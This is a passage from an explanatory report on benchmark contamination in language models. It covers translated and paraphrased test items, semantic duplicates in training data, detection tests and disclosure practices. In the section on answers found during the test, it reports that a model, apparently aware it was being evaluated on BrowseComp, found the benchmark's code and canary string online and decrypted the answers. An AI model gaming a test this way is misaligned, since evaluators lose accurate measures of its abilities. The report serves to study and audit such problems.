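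Nobody knows how much of the 11-point increase came from the leak. At launch, Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than an NVIDIA model with the same architecture, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). But the two models' training data differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the leak's effect either. To find out, the consortium would have to repeat the second stage without the GPQA questions.

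Instead, the team withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the average for every model it had compared. It found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used for evaluation, and removed their questions from QA-base too. It now checks each dataset's splits against the original publication and searches the final training mix for n-grams from its benchmarks. The check on splits would have prevented the leak, but the n-gram search might well have missed it, because the questions were paraphrases and half of the problem was in German.

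### Translated questions

A translation usually shares no n-grams with the original except for numbers, names and formulas, as with the Chinese MATH-500 problems in NVIDIA's post-training data. Machine translation is now a normal way to produce training text. For example, Soofi S was trained on German text from MultiSynt/MT, the translated web corpus that Idahl and colleagues released without decontaminating.

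A model trained on translated test questions can use what it learned to answer the English originals. In the 2023 experiments, Llama 2 13B scored 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on the test questions and options in Chinese.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested smaller amounts of contamination. They finetuned four models on English practice questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions. The table gives the models' accuracy on the English test.

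| Model | No Arabic items | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

Every model improved at every step, but memorised answers can't explain all of the improvement. Llama gained 4.9 points when a tenth of the questions had leaked. If the whole gain came from those questions, the model must have answered about 82% of them correctly. The same calculation gives only 45% when half of the questions had leaked. Much of the early gain more likely came from additional practice with MMLU questions. The models with more Arabic items also trained on more text in total, which Abbas and colleagues name as a weakness of their design. Gemma started below the 25% that random guessing would give, so it may simply have learned the answer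 format.

On XQuAD, a reading test, three models improved with all the Arabic items, but Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. XQuAD supplies the passage with each question, so a model has less to gain from remembering the answer.

The study confirms that training on translated test questions can raise English scores, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from recall. Keeping the amount of training constant and leaving some test questions out of the Arabic data would have made this clearer.

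### Changed numbers and names

Some training problems differ from a test problem only in their details. In a GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In a training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison.

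The answer is 50 for Emil's family and 47 for Diane's. A model that had memorised 47 would get the test problem wrong, but one that had learned the steps would get both right. An exact-match check misses the similarity between the two problems because the names, numbers and sentence order differ.

The search tool in *SoftMatcha 2* can find some of these cases. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and accepts a phrase if its words are similar enough to those in the query. It also allows added or missing words, with a smaller penalty for common ones such as "the". To check a benchmark question, the researchers split it into overlapping runs of 10 tokens and searched for each run in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They flagged the question if at least 80% of its runs had a close match.

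This added 36 problems to the 338 exact matches. Eighteen of the 36 had the same meaning as text in the corpus, 11 had the same template with different numbers, and seven were false alarms. One of the template matches was a MATH problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The web page used 139 and 19 instead, and the solution came right after the question.

The increase of about a tenth may understate how much exact matching misses, because the tool compares texts word by word. It can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss the reworded problem about Janet's ducks. Some of the 18 matches with the same meaning differed from the original by little more than a comma. To find problems that share only their logic, researchers need to compare whole texts.

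### The same task in different code

Two programs can do the same job but share hardly any text. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The reference solution does this in one line with Python's built-in sum function. CodeAlpaca contains the same task with a different function name and a loop that adds the numbers one at a time.

The copy can even be in another programming language. In the 2023 study, CodeLlama 13B's score on the Python test rose from 36.0% to 48.2% after it was trained on HumanEval solutions translated into C. With versions in five languages, it reached 67.1%. The model had learned something about the tasks that didn't depend on the exact code, although the five-language set also gave it more material to train on.

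### Solutions without their questions

A solution can appear in the training data without its question. This is a particular risk with SWE-bench Verified, because each project's later code contains the fix but not the benchmark's description of the task. decon looks for the question first, so without a match it would never compare the solution.

OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026), the company found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce some of the fixes exactly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, in which reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description didn't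 mention, so a model that uses that name has probably seen the fix.

A developer can search for the reference solutions as well as the questions. This works best for long, distinctive solutions, because short ones often consist of common code and would produce many false matches.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues have made the most thorough search for leaks of this kind in a real model's training data. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes paraphrases and more general problems with the same solution. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. A training example does the same job with a function that calls itself, whereas the reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished items.

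The researchers searched Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data and a 1% sample of the earlier data. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the most similar 0.1% of training examples, then had a language model judge up to 100 of these from each dataset. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

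| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages are low partly because the pairs came from midtraining and post-training data that Ettinger and colleagues had already run through an exact-match filter, so most of the copies that such a filter can catch were gone. On an unfiltered corpus, the same methods would probably remove a larger share. But the table shows that a developer can apply a standard filter and still leave many equivalent problems in the data.

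The researchers checked the judge's decisions against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. When one task merely contained the other, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Because of the misses and the small sample of pre-training data, the researchers describe their results as lower bounds.

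False positives, however, inflate the count, because one mistake is enough to mark a test item as duplicated. If the judge checks 100 unrelated candidates for each item and has a 1.4% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it will find a false duplicate for about 76% of the items. The second model should have corrected many of these mistakes, but probably not all.

The results for the closest matches are more convincing because the judge has far fewer chances to make a mistake. The most similar training example was a semantic duplicate for about 90% of the MBPP items and 28% of the CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is therefore solid. For CodeForces, the true share could be well below 76%, but it could also be higher because the researchers didn't search the whole corpus.

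### What training on them does

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by finetuning Olmo 3 Instruct on versions of half of a benchmark's items and testing it on the originals of both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, which are long stories in which the reader has to work out who committed the murder. A program had generated each MuSR story from a tree of facts and inferences, so the researchers could produce a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same tree. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

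The table gives the model's accuracy on the half it had trained on, then on the other half. For ZebraLogic, the semantic duplicates are paraphrases. The last row is for training examples that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
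| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar examples | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. The gain on the unseen half can't come from memorised answers, so the model must have learned something that all the stories have in common. That could be a way of reasoning about suspects, or just patterns in how the program wrote the stories. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves, although the 7-point gain on the unseen half is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

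The method didn't work for ZebraLogic. Paraphrased puzzles made almost no difference, and accuracy fell by more than 8 points when the researchers also shuffled the clues and swapped the categories. They suspect that these changes made the puzzles and the written reasoning too different from the test. The model had also already seen about half of the puzzles because of the earlier leak.

Half a benchmark is a large share of a small finetuning set, so the researchers ran a second experiment at the rate they estimate semantic duplicates occur naturally. For MBPP, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training examples were semantic duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 examples for each test item. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary instruction examples from Olmo 3's data and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. They trained three base models on this mix and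 on the original 10,000 examples, for ten epochs each.

| Base model | Gain over the clean run, copied mysteries | Gain over the clean run, held-out mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All three gains on the held-out mysteries are statistically significant, but the Olmo 3 gain is weaker than it looks. Halfway through training, the two Olmo runs were level on these mysteries. The clean run then dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated run finished at about 62%, only 5 points above the clean run's earlier score. The evidence from the Qwen models is stronger because their clean runs improved with training and their contaminated runs improved much more.

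The "natural rate" also needs some care because it comes from MBPP, a set of short, basic programming tasks of a kind that is very common. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so its natural rate is close to zero. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the contaminated mix, far more than any real dataset is likely to contain. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens to a benchmark of common tasks than of what has happened to MuSR.

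### Contamination or legitimate practice?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove equivalent problems. Flattening a list is a standard exercise in programming courses. At the estimated rate, the 2 million instruction examples for Olmo 3 Instruct would include about 800 equivalents of each MBPP task. Removing them all would take out much of what a beginner needs to know, and a model that learns to flatten lists from 800 examples has still gained a real ability.

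Some developers deliberately train on benchmark-like questions. Droste and colleagues regret including GPQA, but they defend QA-base's approach of paraphrasing the questions that benchmarks publish for practice. They note that the developers of Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 used similar data. Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss a broader objection to their own work, which is that a developer may not care whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks and may instead try to include every common task in the training data. On this view, if the model is useful to its users, it may not matter how it learned the tasks.

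The opposing argument is that people read a MuSR score as a measure of how well a model reasons about a complicated story. If training on 125 mysteries raises the score on 125 others by 20 points and improves nothing else, the score measures skill at MuSR instead. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. They accept that developers may want to cover all common tasks, but think those developers should say openly that the test no longer measures performance on new kinds of problem. A model that has practised every common task might still fail at an uncommon one.

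*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* raises a similar concern about problems that differ only in their numbers, because a model may learn the solution pattern and fail on anything else. It leaves open whether such problems count as contamination.

Both sides can agree to test whether the gains carry over to a related benchmark. If practice on MBPP tasks has made a model better at programming, the model should also do better on HumanEval. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, Olmo 3's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. After training on exact copies instead, it fell to 49.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. This suggests that the model learned some programming from varied versions of the tasks but mostly learned the answers from exact copies.

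The test was inconclusive for the other two benchmarks. The researchers compared MuSR with TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, and Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective stayed at about 28%. But TrueDetective is so hard for Olmo 3 that this score is close to random guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve slightly on it. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those.

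A better comparison would use a benchmark that needs the same skill, was written by different people and is easy enough for the model to get a good share right. Training a model on new MuSR-style mysteries that don't correspond to any test item would also help. If those raised the score just as much, the gain would come from practice with the format, not from the duplicates.

In the meantime, it makes sense to judge a training example by where it came from. An example made from a test question, as in the Soofi S case, is contamination even if the model also learns something useful from it, because the test determined what the model practises. If an example resembles a test question only because the task is common, the developer can reasonably keep it. But the developer should then report the score alongside one from a related benchmark, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend, so that readers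 can see whether the model has improved at more than one test.

### Answers found during the test

Many models can now search the web while they answer, so they can find a benchmark's answers during the test even if their training data contains none of them. No check of the training data will reveal this.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question number. In the next, the model finds material about the question that narrows the search. In the worst, it opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer, which it can simply copy.

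Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In a test where several copies of the model worked together, Anthropic found that 11 answers had come from leaked benchmark material. It blocked the pages and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the questions gives a fairer result than marking all 11 wrong, which would have lowered the score to about 85.9%.

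Most of the leaks were in ordinary places such as research papers and blog posts, according to pkm-wiki's summary of Anthropic's findings, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp encrypts its answers, but in two runs the model concluded that it was probably taking a test, worked out which one, found the benchmark's code and canary string online, and decrypted the answers.

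Encryption and canary strings can help keep a benchmark out of training data, but they don't stop a model that can search the web and run code from finding the answers during a test. The people running the test have to block pages that contain the answers and read the record of what the model looked up. They can still miss cases. In a separate test with a single copy of the model, Anthropic overlooked three leaked answers in its first search of the records and found them only after improving its detection program.

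## Judging a model whose training data is closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the training data of their main models private, so most people who read a benchmark score cannot search that data for the benchmark's items. They can instead read what the developer discloses about its checks and test the model for signs of memorisation.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI published its exact matching rule for GPT-4, and Google did the same for PaLM, so readers can work out which copies each check would miss. More recent disclosures can be vaguer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the card's section on training data, Anthropic lists removing duplicates and classifying text among its cleaning methods, but doesn't say whether it searched for benchmark items, at which stages or by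 what rule. The card for the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section on decontamination, but the newer card's table of contents lists no such section.

Anthropic discusses contamination for some benchmarks. ArXivMath, for example, takes its problems from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. The June 2026 set has 49 problems, and Mythos 5.1's knowledge also extends to June 2026. Anthropic says that some of the abstracts may have entered the training data by accident and that it hasn't checked. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, 4.6 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead is about two problems, so a small leak could account for it. Anthropic holds the data and could have searched it for one month's abstracts with little effort.

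For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked web pages that discuss the benchmark, had another Claude model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. These steps deal with answers found during the test, not with questions in the training data. DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch, so the tasks can't appear in data collected before they existed, but developers who collect data after the tasks' publication may pick them up.

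More detail is available for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic offered only to a limited group of partners. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of outside notes on the model's system card, Anthropic decontaminated the training corpus and filtered images with perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar codes. Anthropic expected some leaks to remain. For SWE-bench, it had a Claude model compare each solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability of memorisation. Copied comments raise the estimate, but matching code that any competent programmer would write does not.

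*Section 6*, another page of the same notes, reports that the pass rate stayed stable when Anthropic varied the cut-off for flagging solutions as suspicious. But this audit can only catch memorisation that shows in the final code. It could miss a model that has memorised which file to change, or what the hidden tests require, but writes the fix differently.

### Looking for unusually high probabilities

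Training makes a text easier for a model to predict. The simplest outside test therefore measures the average log-probability of a benchmark item's tokens:

L = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token T)],

where T is the number of tokens and each probability depends on the tokens before it. A value close to zero means that the model finds the text easy to predict. Some versions of the test use only the least probable tokens, because a text the model hasn't seen usually contains a few surprises. All of them need the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which a developer who offers only a chat service can withhold.

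It is hard to know how well a model would predict an item it hasn't seen, since simple text is easy to predict anyway. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews experiments on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Tests that use a model's predictions to detect training data did barely better than chance at telling documents in the training part of the Pile from documents in its held-out part. The models had seen most training documents about once, and many held-out documents had near-copies in the training part.

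Other experiments gave much better results, but several compared older documents that the model had seen with newer ones that it hadn't. Researchers later showed that a classifier can separate such groups by topic and style alone, without using the language model. High accuracy on this kind of comparison is therefore poor evidence that a test detects memorisation.

A weak signal from single items can add up over a whole dataset. Suppose seen items score d standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average, and the tester has n of each. The expected test statistic is about

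t = d × √(n/2).

With d = 0.1, t is about 22 for 100,000 items, 2.2 for 1,000 and 0.9 for the 164 problems in HumanEval. A one-sided test at the 10% level requires a t of about 1.3, so a small benchmark may have too few items for the test to detect contamination, even if the model has seen all of them.

People with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activations. Braun trained simple classifiers to distinguish benchmark items from reference items using these activations and found no clear sign of contamination, even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction to the test.

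### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that doesn't require knowing how predictable an unseen item should be. Benchmark creators publish their items in a file, in a fixed order. The tester measures the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole file in that order, then in many random orders. A model that has trained on the file may assign a higher log-probability to the published order, because it has learned which item comes next.

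Suppose the tester tries 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file and the order carries no information, the published order is simply one of 100 equally likely arrangements, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. In general,

p = (1 + k)/(1 + m),

where m is the number of random orders and k is how many of them score at least as high as the published one. This p-value is valid however easy or hard the items are, because every arrangement contains the same items.

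The test requires the published order to be arbitrary. If the creators sorted the questions by topic, a model that was never trained on the file could still assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The tester can avoid this by shuffling questions only within each topic.

Braun points out that the test detects only a copy of the whole file. It misses paraphrases, files in another format and questions that leaked one at a time, such as those on a quiz website. Shuffling the examples before training would also remove most of the signal. A very low p-value is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on the file, but a high one is only weak evidence that the training data contained no benchmark items.

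### Adding an example to the prompt

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called CoDeC, which compares the average log-probability a model assigns to a benchmark item with and without another item from the same benchmark in front of it. If the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark, it usually predicts the item better with the added example, which provides the benchmark's format and vocabulary. A model that has been trained on the benchmark gains little from the example, which may even disrupt its recall.

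The contamination score is the percentage of items that become harder to predict. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, although some reach 60%, and the researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because a very diverse benchmark can give any model a middling score. About 100 items are enough for a stable result.

In the main CoDeC experiment, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons. With simpler probability tests, the figure was between 76% and 90%. But the seen datasets were parts of large training corpora, and the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites. The result shows that CoDeC can separate these two kinds of text, but it does not show that CoDeC can distinguish a benchmark's test questions from its practice questions.

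In another experiment, Zawalski and colleagues finetuned a model on part of MMLU, and MMLU questions that the model had never seen also got high scores. They regard this as useful, because a model that has specialised in one benchmark's style may do worse elsewhere. They also say that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. The experiment suggests that the score can't show whether a developer removed the test questions but kept the practice ones, so checking that requires a different test.

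### How often the tests are right

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three tests on 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters. For most of these models, they knew or could infer whether the developers had trained on the data. The tests gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The next table totals the results for each test, counting inconclusive answers as failures.

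| Test | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

LLM Dataset Inference combines several probability measures and checks whether a suspect dataset scores higher than a reference set that the model hasn't seen. It did well on the Pythia models, with 28 correct answers out of 32, because the Pile's held-out documents make a good reference set. CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, seen or unseen, so it was right exactly half the time.

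Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no reference set exists. It trains a small model to write artificial endings for the suspect texts and uses those endings as the reference. With only 2,000 documents per dataset, a simple classifier could usually tell the artificial endings from real ones without any information from the model under test, and the method got 12 of 32 Pythia cases right. It got 23 right when the generator was trained on nearly all the available text, but few benchmarks have enough text for that. GSM8K's test set was too small to run the method.

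The results were worse for OLMo 2 models after post-training. The researchers knew that post-training had included GSM8K's training split, and they assumed that MMLU and DROP were not in the training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that it was detecting differences in style or difficulty between training and test splits. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in nine, while answering "not trained" every time would have given the right answer in 15.

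*Gaperon* found copies of about 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's data, so the answer key used to score contamination tests may be wrong for MMLU. If both splits had leaked, a test that compares them would show no difference, and some of its results that count as correct would be false negatives.

Post-training data is also hard to detect because the datasets are small and the signal is weaker. In OLMo 2, CoDeC scores were highest for pre-training sources, lower for post-training datasets, and lowest for benchmarks used only for evaluation, but the groups' scores overlapped. In medical models, LLM Dataset Inference detected only 4 of the 14 cases in which a model had trained on a benchmark's training split.

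The study's results for companies that don't fully disclose their data call for caution. LLM Dataset Inference flagged Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 for GSM8K's training split, and Google's Gemma 3 was the only family it didn't flag. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on that split. Gemma's low CoDeC scores support this, but LLM Dataset Inference can't establish it, because it missed ten of 14 known cases. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve all three tests.

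### Asking the model to recite the benchmark

A tester can also ask a model to reproduce benchmark items, which requires no access to probabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this on a large scale. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly mention, yet GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

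OpenAI then had GPT-5 question another model about each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of the other model. It could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much the other model had revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. People reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

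OpenAI published one strong example for each of the three models it tested:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a fragment of the description, and gave the exact code change.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task number and the topic of the bug. It named the file and function, and quoted the changed lines and the comment above them word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number, and produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

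A model is very unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word, so these examples are strong evidence that the models had seen the solutions. They may have learned them from the software projects' public code rather than from a copy of the benchmark, but the effect on the score is the same. OpenAI reported neither the number of affected tasks nor a comparison with tasks the models couldn't have seen, so the audit can't show how much the scores were inflated.

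A model that fails to recite a benchmark may still have trained on it. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a leak made solutions easier to predict long before the models could write them out. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests to recite benchmarks.

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and had not gotten a complete fix from any model. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mostly because the tests demand something the description leaves out or gets wrong.

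Passing broken tasks can hint at contamination. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones. In about 30, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient. A model that failed the other 170 could score at most 76.7%. The model with the best reported score, 80.3%, must therefore have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or reproduced them from its training data.

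### Searching the web instead of the corpus

Anyone can check whether a benchmark's questions are on the public web, which supplies much of the training data for most models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) automates this for multiple-choice questions. It searches the web for each question together with its correct answer, then uses a language model to check whether any of the results contains the same item. Pages that only explain the relevant fact don't count. It found 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online.

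To measure the program's accuracy, the researchers had people search for 229 questions with four search engines. The best combination, Google with GPT-5, matched their findings in 71% of cases. When it reported a copy, it was right 86% of the time, but its overall results imply that it found only a little over half of the copies people found. Google's programming interface returns fewer pages than its public search engine.

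Even a perfect web search would show only that a developer could have collected the question. The page may have appeared after training or failed the developer's quality filters. The search would also miss private datasets and synthetic text. Outsiders can also search open corpora such as DCLM, but a developer that doesn't disclose its data may have used different crawls. Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to do better on questions that are online, but those questions may also be easier.

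### Writing new questions of equal difficulty

If a model's high score comes from memory, its score should fall on new questions of the same kind. This test works on any model that answers questions, including one behind a chat service, but the new questions must be matched carefully to the old ones. The problems in GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K, were matched to the originals by the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

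According to *Section 6*, Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer texts from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. To investigate the leak, it tested the model on new variants of the questions. The model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the variants. Memorisation should have made the original score higher than the variant score, so it probably had a limited effect.

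The variants may have been easier than the originals, since every model in the comparison did slightly better on them. If they were 5 points easier, Mythos Preview would have scored about 80.1% on the originals without the leak, and the leak would have added about 3 points. As with flagged items, a tester can allow for this by taking the gap between the two scores for a model known not to have trained on the originals, and subtracting it from the tested model's gap.

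Small leaks remain hard to detect. With 1,000 questions in each set and an accuracy of about 84%, the difference between a model's scores on the two sets has a standard error of 1.6 points. Subtracting a second model's difference usually adds more noise.

For some benchmarks, equivalent questions are hard to write. Anthropic found that its training data contained many of the images in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text. The images had come from textbooks and homework websites. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card because it couldn't construct variants of equal difficulty.

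### Questions to ask about a claim of decontamination

A developer who says only that it decontaminated its data has left out most of what a reader needs to know. The reader can ask:

- Which benchmarks did the developer search for, and did it remove the matches for all of them? The K2 Team searched for 208 and removed matches for 18.
- Did the check cover midtraining and post-training, including the reinforcement learning prompts? That is where the ZebraLogic puzzles got into Olmo 3's data.
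- What counted as a match? A search for shared strings could easily have missed the paraphrased and translated GPQA questions in Soofi S's data.
- Did the developer delete the matches before training, or only rescore the model afterwards?
- Did it test the program on planted benchmark items?
- Were the questions or their answers public before the developer finished collecting data? If so, did anyone search for them, unlike the ArXivMath abstracts?
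- Could the model use the web during the test, and who read the record of what it looked up?
- How does the model do on new questions, or on a related benchmark by different authors?

Readers could answer most of these questions from a full report that gives the matching rule, the counts and both scores. If the developer publishes much less, the last question is the most useful, because outsiders can often investigate it themselves.
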